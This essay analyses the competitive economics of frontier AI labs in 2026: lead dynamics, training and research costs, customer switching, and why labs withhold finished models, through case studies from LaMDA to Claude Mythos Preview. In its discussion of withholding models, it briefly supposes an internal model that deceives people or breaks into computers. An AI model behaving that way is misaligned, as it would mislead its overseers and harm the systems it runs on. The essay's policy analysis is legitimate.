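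That prediction was about what happens after 2026, so it could still come true. But if the leading labs were about to become uncatchable, the gaps would probably be widening by now. Instead, different labs' models took first place within weeks of each other in late 2026, and Meta and SpaceXAI got closer to the leaders. Perhaps Anthropic meant only that new companies wouldn't be able to catch the existing leaders. That claim would be easier to defend, and it fits Gwern's scenario better than it fits a race between the leaders.

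The argument was still central to Anthropic's plans when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company's core business plan was "closing the loop", which means getting AI systems to develop their own successors. In his reading, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He also concluded that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that it is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company but will accept further measures only if they apply to the whole industry. Fortune (2026) had reported a similar position in June, when Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped on the same conditions.

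Whether a lead grows depends on how much it speeds up the leader's research and how quickly spillovers help the follower. Let r be how much faster the leader's research goes for each month of its lead, and let k be how many months of the lead the follower recovers each month by learning from the leader. The lead then changes each month by

r × lead − k.

Suppose each month of lead makes the leader's research 3 per cent faster (r), and the leader also loses a quarter of a month of its lead every month (k). With a four-month lead, its research is 12 per cent faster, so it gains 0.12 months on its rival every month but loses 0.25, and the lead shrinks. With a 12-month lead, it gains 0.36 months and loses 0.25, so the lead grows. The lead grows only if it is longer than k/r, which is a little over eight months.

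These numbers are invented, but a lab that believes in such a tipping point has a reason to accept losses until it gets there, and to keep its work secret. If secrecy reduces k to a tenth of a month, the tipping point falls to just over three months, and the four-month lead grows instead of shrinking. A lab could then rationally rush to develop its next model but release it slowly. The slow release is the opposite of what Ball's argument recommends for a finished model.

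### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The actual size of r is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that AI can't yet design and build its own successor, and may never do so. According to an Anthropic figure reported by the Miami Herald, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code each quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

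Producing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those 30 days become about four and the project takes 74 days, so research goes about 36 per cent faster. The other 70 days are spent on things such as choosing experiments and waiting for training runs to finish. Some of the extra code may also be less useful than what people used to write by hand.

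Even if research does build on itself, the follower may not give up. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models a race in which a company is more likely to succeed the more research it has already done. A leader with a lot of knowledge can rely on it and spend less, which gives the follower a chance to catch up by spending more.

Gilbert explains that the result depends on what extra experience is worth. The follower always invests more than the leader if each addition to a company's knowledge helps less than the last. If each addition helps more, a company has a strong reason to build up its knowledge, but a follower still works to catch up once it has enough of its own. When Anthropic talks about closing the loop, it assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier. The leading followers, with their large research staffs and strong models, may already know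 enough to keep trying to catch up.

### Running out of money first

A lead that eventually compounds does not help a lab that goes bankrupt first. Suppose a lab has to make three leaps to reach the tipping point, costing $5 billion, $15 billion and $45 billion, and each earns back only 80 per cent of its cost. The lab loses $1 billion, then $3 billion, then $9 billion, for a total of $13 billion. If it can afford to lose only $10 billion, it will fail during the third leap and would have done better not to start, even if a fourth leap would have made it unbeatable.

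Anthropic has large reserves, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that Anthropic will lose the interest it earns on its cash as it spends the money. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so falling prices affect it directly. A commentator quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) adds that Anthropic gets much of its computing power from companies that also compete with it. Those suppliers could probably survive a long race better than Anthropic.

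Customers may also be unwilling to pay for the best model. Tunguz, an investor, reports that models below the state of the art process 84 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service for buying access to many companies' models. The six models that handle most of that text deliver about 77 per cent of the frontier's performance at 2.5 per cent of the price of Claude Fable 5.

But these figures measure the amount of text, not spending. If the other 16 per cent were priced like Fable 5 and the 84 per cent at a fortieth of that, almost nine-tenths of the spending would go to frontier models. This is a rough estimate, because frontier models' prices vary and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. It does suggest that a lab can lose most traffic to cheaper models and still have a good reason to stay at the frontier.

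### Why labs talk about a race

People who say AI labs are in a race often benefit when others believe them. In 2023 Anthropic predicted that the leading labs would soon be too far ahead to catch, which gave investors a reason to invest quickly. In 2026 the Miami Herald observed that the company's safety warnings and its growth ran "on the same calendar". Ball's argument against delays helps every lab with a finished model to sell, including the one he was joining.

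Calls to slow down can serve a lab's business interests just as well. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that labs may be sincere about pacing, which means deliberately advancing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He adds that a pause would also help their business by giving them time to deal with the consequences of their models' rapid progress. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best way to attract buyers. A lab may therefore talk about a race when it wants money for training, then switch to pacing when investors start to worry about the cost.

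A prospectus is better evidence than a pitch or an interview, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list everything that might go wrong, so Anthropic's warning that it could lose to its rivals is partly a standard legal precaution.

Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force it to race other labs. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. If competition forces Anthropic to move ahead, the pressure comes mainly from customers who can leave, researchers who can work elsewhere and data-centre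 contracts it has already signed.

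## What a lead costs, how long it lasts and what it earns

In the two-lab example, a leap cost $5 billion, a follower paid 40 per cent of that, and a lab gained $1.5 billion a month by leading or lost as much by trailing. These numbers were invented, but some can be checked against the accounts Anthropic published in late 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### What labs spend

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It estimated that the chips and energy for GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a cost of $40 million would rise to about $550 million in three years.

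Labs now spend far more than that on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026. Sacra, an investment research company, puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter alone at $9.863 billion in its profile of the company. The table shows the year so far, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
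|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | about 3.4 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | about 5.6 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

These quarterly accounts are unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The audited annual accounts show revenue of only $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Computing rented at short notice costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. A lab that pays this premium probably has few idle chips on which it could train at almost no extra cost.

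Anthropic's future bills are much larger. By November it had signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months of September, compared with about $39 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and that about half of the total is due before 2031. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the company's cash, investments and available credit at $146.6 billion. Much of the computing will serve customers, so the contracts don't measure the cost of advancing the frontier.

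Less is public about OpenAI. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to financial accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that nearly half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing.

### Cheap training runs and expensive research

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. Some of the models below 10^26 had pushed the frontier forward, which seems hard to reconcile with bills of this size. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. As 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)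 reports, he also wrote that better methods had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thought a lab might even stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million to $280 million, less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. This estimate is based on Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training, which can do about 10^15 operations a second. A training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so one chip would need about 69 million hours, at $2 to $4 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which together could finish the run in less than two days.

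The statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter here. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. But even a run five times as large would cost at most $1.4 billion, about a seventh of the quarterly bill. According to backslashN, the total also includes post-training, so Anthropic hasn't just moved the expense to a stage it didn't count.

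Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, especially just after selling shares. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish admitted publishing the figure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. He also supported a lower threshold for regulation, 10^25 operations, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules. The claim that methods matter most is not unusual. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress.

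Advances are still expensive, but most of the money seems to go into finding out what to do. Kaplan called computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, artificially generated data and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the improvements that took significant computing to develop, the amount needed doubled every year.

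Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that shows what it costs to go faster:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

If a lab doubles its research computing and changes nothing else, its progress speeds up by about 37 per cent. To double its speed with computing alone, it would need nearly five times as much. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not. The exponents are consistent with one company's computing bill, which nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

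Suppose a leap costs $5 billion, with $4.8 billion spent on research and $0.2 billion on the final training run. A lab that has already done the research saves only $0.2 billion by cancelling the run. To save much more, it has to cut research, which also contributes to later models. High costs are therefore a much better reason to run a smaller research organisation for years, as Microsoft did in 2025, than to skip one model.

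They also make C harder to measure, since the accounts don't list a price per leap. If between a third and two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter computing went to research, it spent $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion on research computing, before salaries. Over about the same months, its best released model improved from 169.9 to 177.4 points on Anthropic's internal capability index. If that counts as one leap, C was roughly $3 billion to $7 billion. The $5 billion in the example is a reasonable guess, though it may be several times too high or too low for another lab.

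### What a follower pays

In the illustration above, a follower that could skip all the research would pay $0.2 billion out of $5 billion, so c would be 0.04. Real followers can't skip all of it, but some have trained comparable models with much less compute.

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training computing next to scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges the results of many tests into one number. Three of its entries show how loosely the two are connected:

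| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it using about an eleventh of the training compute. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative, and differences of two or three points are within its margin of error. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of distilling Claude, so some of the saving may have come from copying. The comparison excludes the compute Moonshot used for experiments.

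How much a follower can learn from the leader depends partly on whether the leader's gains come from data or model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using published methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. An employee who changes jobs can reproduce a design trick from memory, but not a carefully built dataset. A follower can get round this through distillation, which uses a stronger model's answers as training data.

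These experiments were tiny, using no more than 10^19 operations, and may have missed methods that work only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower with few chips would gain little from learning such a technique.

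Labs act as if spillovers were valuable. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Keeping customers from copying can also cost a lab revenue. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who break its rules supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Only some of them are distillers, but banning all the rule-breakers would have cost about $2 billion in sales.

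The value of c for the whole cost of a leap therefore remains mostly guesswork. Microsoft's claim about MAI-Base-2 suggests 0.25 for pre-training, and Kimi K2.5 suggests about 0.1 for the whole training run. A follower that gets half of the leader's methods for free and has to discover the rest at full cost would pay a little over half of C. Together, these estimates give a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

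### How long first place lasts

In the same Epoch AI table, the company in first place on the ECI changed about six times between July 2025 and March 2026.

| New leader | Date | Points above the previous best | Days until another company passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 0.2 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2.6 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 0.7 | 70 |
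| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 0.7 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 1.1 | at least 75 |

The first five leads lasted seven weeks on average. Most were also too small to be sure of. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150, for example, but its true level could plausibly be anywhere from 146 to 158. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved on the previous best by more than two points.

A clearer case is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this one release equalled roughly four months of progress. Yet by 17 November Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 still led by 179.4 to 176.4 on Anthropic's own version of the index, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings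 and GPT-6.2 Astra at publicly available ones.

In the example, L is the time a lab needs to draw level if it starts only after its rival's leap. Anthropic's eight days in front don't measure that. If they did, a leap could hardly ever earn back its cost, since at $1.5 billion a month Anthropic would have earned an extra $0.4 billion from being ahead. OpenAI can't have developed GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days. It must have been working on the model long before it saw Fable 5.2, which means that both labs leapt, both paid, and neither got ahead for long. The frequent changes of first place mostly reflect this outcome, and they are weak evidence of how far behind OpenAI would have been if it had waited.

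Companies that follow the leading labs give some idea of how long a lead lasts. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These two figures are hard to reconcile, because eight points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Individual models often lagged by more than four months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro had five months earlier.

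Another comparison, of 17 tests, found longer gaps. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test, such as 60 per cent, and an open-weight model matching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such marks in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. By mid-2026 the gap was about four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

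The difference most likely arises because the ECI includes many public tests. A lab can train on their questions, deliberately or by accident, and so look closer to the frontier than it is. But private tests can make the gap look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may not be set up properly. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score first by luck.

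OpenAI or Google would probably catch up faster than these companies, since they have many more chips and researchers. But money doesn't always help a lab catch up quickly. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. If the cause was the same, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of an advance that everybody knew existed. An L of three to ten months seems plausible for a lab that waits.

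Rankings of released models may also understate a lab's lead. Anthropic had an internal model in September that scored higher than Fable 5.2 did in November, so its lead over rivals' products may have been longer than it appears from the public dates.

### Whether customers follow the best model

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had become worse relative to OpenAI's, as users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If he is right, the slowdown gives a rough idea of B, the profit a lab loses each month by being behind.

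Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. If it had risen by $6.8 billion again, Anthropic would have taken in about $0.5 billion a month more. If it had grown by another 144 per cent, which nobody could reasonably expect, Anthropic would have taken in $3.8 billion a month more. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab keeps three-quarters of its revenue after paying to serve customers. On that basis, the lost profit was between $0.35 billion and $2.8 billion a month.

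But several other things happened at the same time. GPT-6 Astra seems to have been on sale for only the last few weeks of the quarter. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and claims that people use less AI in summer. The American government's restrictions on Fable 5 may have hurt sales. And a company that has to rent chips at short notice may have been unable to serve everyone who wanted to pay. In that case, a better model would have earned it little extra until it had more chips.

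The second quarter fits even less well with the idea that leading brings in revenue. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, the fastest growth in its accounts, yet for most of that quarter its best generally available model, Opus 4.7, trailed GPT-5.5 on the ECI by 156.2 to 158.2. Fable 5 came out only in June. Perhaps customers cared more about programming, where Anthropic was strong, than about general ability, or perhaps a two-point gap was too small to notice.

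OpenAI led the ECI for much of 2025 and its total revenue was about $1.1 billion a month, so the extra profit from leading can't have been anywhere near $1.5 billion a month. By late 2026, when revenues were larger, an extra $1.5 billion a month of profit would have required about $2 billion more monthly revenue at the same margin, or 35 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the time.

The evidence from prices is mixed. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is under 4 per cent of its sales. Some of the cuts came with new versions, which may have been cheaper to run, and the accounts don't separate these from cuts Anthropic made to keep up with rivals. Sacra describes OpenAI's price cuts as aggressive. One of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked third on OpenRouter in mid-August by the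 amount of text processed, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, but such rankings don't measure how much business Anthropic had lost.

Prices also don't simply follow quality. In early November Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from Fable 5.1 and $20 for Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 scored higher on Anthropic's index, 177.4 to 174.6. Fable may cost more to run, or be better at long projects, which the index doesn't measure well. A rival that matched Fable's score wouldn't necessarily be able to charge as much.

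### How easily customers can leave

A lab that falls behind loses little if its customers are slow to switch, but Anthropic's customers have signed few long contracts. In September they had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue. Most of Anthropic's income comes from customers who pay by usage. Sacra says companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new release changes which is better at a task.

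Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to quality. Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. This shows that a customer can switch, but not that a rival's model being a few points better would be enough to make it switch.

Large customers make B hard to predict. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 21 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter. If they had moved half their spending to a rival, Anthropic would have lost about $0.6 billion of revenue a month. Thousands of small customers could have left with much less effect.

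Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that a typical group of existing customers was spending nine times as much as a year before. Because this measures the group's total spending, it can be this high even if many customers leave. If half of them left and the rest spent 18 times as much, the figure would be the same. It also doesn't measure how much those customers were spending with OpenAI.

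### Putting the ranges into the example

The evidence supports these ranges for late 2026. The dollar figures come mainly from Anthropic and might be quite different for Google, which uses its models in many of its own products.

| Quantity | Range | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C, the cost of a leap | $3–7 billion | Estimated from measured spending; the share that goes to research is assumed |
| c, the fraction a follower pays | 0.1–0.6 | Estimated for training; unknown for research |
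| L, the lead over a lab that waited | 3–10 months | Estimated from followers' measured lags; unknown for a leading lab |
| G, the monthly gain from leading | $0–2.8 billion | Unknown; the upper figure assumes that a leader gains what a trailing lab loses |
| B, the monthly loss from trailing | $0.35–2.8 billion | Unknown; guessed from one slow quarter |

All four outcomes are possible within these ranges. With a $5 billion leap, a four-month lead and a follower that pays 40 per cent, overtaking pays if G is above $1.25 billion a month, and keeping up pays if B is above $0.75 billion:

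| G | B | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Both leap, whatever they expect |
| $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | Each leaps only if it expects the other to |
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Neither leaps |
| $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | One leaps and the other follows |

Changing G or B by half a billion dollars a month, less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, is enough to turn one of these games into another. Nobody outside the labs can measure G or B that precisely, and the labs may not be able to either.

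The amount of revenue that would have to move between labs is easier to judge. The next table keeps the $5 billion cost, the 40 per cent and the three-quarters margin, and uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion a month.

| Lead time | Extra revenue that makes overtaking pay | Lost revenue that makes keeping up pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 24% |
| 6 months | 20% | 12% |
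| 10 months | 12% | 7% |

A six-month lead could plausibly raise a lab's revenue by a fifth, given that even a disappointing quarter in this market means growth of 47 per cent. It seems even more plausible that falling six months behind would reduce revenue by an eighth, because few customers have long contracts. But if the lead, L, is nearer three months, going first makes sense only if customers respond very strongly, and Anthropic's second quarter gives reason to doubt that they would for a modest lead.

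Anthropic and OpenAI both leapt in November 2026, but that doesn't show that leaping is always the better choice. They would also have leapt if each had preferred to stay put but expected the other to leap.

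## Whether labs hold back finished models, and for what reasons

When Anthropic and OpenAI overtook each other in November 2026, each had a stronger model than the one it released. Gwern's theory of competitive reserves predicts this, but a lab can have many other reasons to hold back a model. For example, the model may cost too much to run, or its safety tests may not be finished.

### How far ahead the internal models are

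Labs normally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing before a possible release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). At least one of the four, Anthropic, then had an internal model well ahead of its released products. It had been using Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks when it announced the model on 7 April, so its staff must have had it by 24 February, during METR's assessment.

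METR took care not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, and the clearest figures on the gap come from Anthropic itself. In December 2026 Kaplan published scores for three unreleased models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 lists them along with the released ones:

| Month in 2026 | Best internal model | Best released model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
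| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 |

Anthropic's best released model improved by 9.5 points between June and November, or 1.9 points a month. At that rate, the November gap equals about three and a half months of progress. The August model's advantage lasted only until September, when the higher-scoring Opus 5.5 became available to customers.

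OpenAI has published less. Its unreleased November model predicts the company's own code with an error of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders have no test scores they could use to estimate how many months ahead the unreleased model is.

The labs have also used unreleased models to get results that anyone can examine. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results are better evidence of the models' power than of their lead over released models, because the labs may have used far more computing on each problem than a customer would.

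### What each explanation predicts

Labs usually say that they hold a model back for safety. Outsiders can't see motives, but different motives should lead to different behaviour.

| Reason for holding a model back | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | The lab blocks particular abilities, such as hacking, but lets trusted users have them. Release follows new safeguards. |
| Unfinished safety work | The delay ends when the tests do. If the lab fears the model's own behaviour, it also restricts internal use. |
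| High serving cost or scarce chips | Prices are high and usage limits strict. Release follows new chips or a cheaper version. |
| Government review | Several labs wait at once, and each releases its model soon after officials decide. |
| Risk to an existing business | Established companies wait and newcomers don't. The delay ends when a newcomer attacks the business. |
| Protection from imitation | The lab hides whatever copiers need most, and waits longest when it is furthest ahead. |
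| Competitive reserve | The model is ready to sell, and the lab releases it within days or weeks of a rival's launch. |

Whether a lab uses a withheld model internally is especially good evidence of why it withheld it. A lab that worries about criminals can safely let its own engineers use the model, provided nobody steals it. But if the worry is that the model will deceive people or break into computers, withholding it from customers helps much less when engineers are still running it on the lab's systems. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

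In the two-lab example, releasing a finished model was always profitable, but that holds only if the lab has chips to spare. Suppose a set of chips earns $100 million a month running a medium-sized model. A larger model needs five times as many chips for each answer, but customers will pay only three times as much per answer. The same chips would then earn only $60 million a month running the larger model. A lab that is short of chips should therefore sell the medium model and keep the larger one for itself, while a lab with idle chips should sell both.

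### LaMDA

Google introduced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. It let the public try a few narrow demonstrations from August 2022, and opened Bard, a general chatbot, in March 2023, 22 months after introducing LaMDA. At launch, Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

Google said it was being careful. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that wrong answers could do far more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. His concern proved reasonable two months later, when an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

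But Google also had a business to protect. It earned about $162 billion in 2022 from search and related advertising, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021, reportedly frustrated that Google wouldn't release their work. Their start-up, Character.AI, released a public chatbot in September 2022. They knew much of what Google knew about building such a system, but they had no search engine or famous name to lose. Arrow's replacement effect predicts that a company with no existing business at risk has more reason to release a new product.

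Cost may also have led Google to choose the smaller version for Bard. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

Google had little competition from chatbots until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 prompted it to end its delay. It announced Bard 68 days after that release and opened it to users after 111 days. A company holding back a competitive model wouldn't have needed almost four months to launch a weakened version of one it had announced in 2021. Protecting search, fear of embarrassment and the cost of generating answers are all consistent with the delay. These reasons are hard to separate because the size of Google's business was what made a mistake so expensive.

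### GPT-4

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Microsoft had already been using it in Bing for five weeks. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and more reliable, and it had asked outside experts to try to get dangerous help from the model. GPT-4 was well ahead of anything OpenAI's rivals were selling. Google hadn't opened Bard to the public yet, and Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4.

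The New York Times later reported that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders feared rivals would release chatbots first. They responded by rushing out ChatGPT, which used an older model than GPT-4. If OpenAI had been holding a finished GPT-4 in reserve to answer competitors, this would have been an excellent time to release it. GPT-4 therefore probably wasn't ready, which fits the explanation that labs delay releases to finish safety work.

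Chips were scarce, and soon after the launch OpenAI limited paying users to 25 messages every three hours. But a company can release a model and ration it this way, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI waited.

A wish not to speed up the race can't explain much of the delay either. OpenAI had asked forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might affect its competitors, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race down. OpenAI reported this prediction in a document it published the day it released the model.

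### Claude 3.5 Opus

In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its new generation, later that year, but it never did. In November Amodei said Anthropic still planned to release it. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained the model successfully but was using it to produce training data for the medium-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Sonnet was much cheaper to run, and this help had made it good enough that selling Opus no longer made economic sense.

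Amodei, the head of Anthropic, contradicted an important part of this in a January 2025 essay, where he wrote that the company had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". He might have meant only the first version of 3.5 Sonnet and not the improved one released in October 2024, but he didn't distinguish between them. He also didn't say what had become of Opus. Outsiders can conclude at most that Anthropic planned a large model, probably trained it and decided against selling it. The claim that Anthropic secretly used it to train Sonnet rests on one report.

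The denial doesn't affect the economic argument. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that 3.5 Opus was better than its predecessor, but by less than Anthropic had hoped given its size and cost. If so, Anthropic was in the position of the lab whose chips earn $100 million with one model and $60 million with another. Anthropic probably wasn't holding the model in reserve to respond to a competitor, since OpenAI fully released o1, its first reasoning model, that December, and Anthropic didn't respond by releasing 3.5 Opus. Its next Opus model came out in May 2025 as part of a new generation.

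### The gold-medal model

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI said it wouldn't release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which it launched in August, was a different model. Acharya and Delaney used the case in *The Hidden AI Frontier* to argue that labs increasingly have internal systems well ahead of what the public can use.

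Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini two days after OpenAI. It was more open than OpenAI about why it wouldn't sell that version to everyone. The model took hours to work through a hard problem. On 1 August Google gave subscribers a faster version, which reached only bronze-medal standard, and offered the full version to a small group of mathematicians.

OpenAI's model may have been similarly slow. It was also a research experiment, and turning one into a product takes time. Nothing about the model suggests that OpenAI particularly feared misuse. If OpenAI was holding it in reserve against competitors, it would have been most useful in the days after Google caught up, but OpenAI kept to its schedule. The delay has no clear end date, because OpenAI could use the same methods in later products without saying so. By late November, DeepSeek had released a model that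 anyone could download and that reached gold-medal standard on the same problems, so any lead in mathematics that OpenAI was protecting lasted about four months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the most important case, because Anthropic said when it announced the finished model that it wouldn't sell it to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic wrote that this "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. Instead, it gave the model to a limited set of companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

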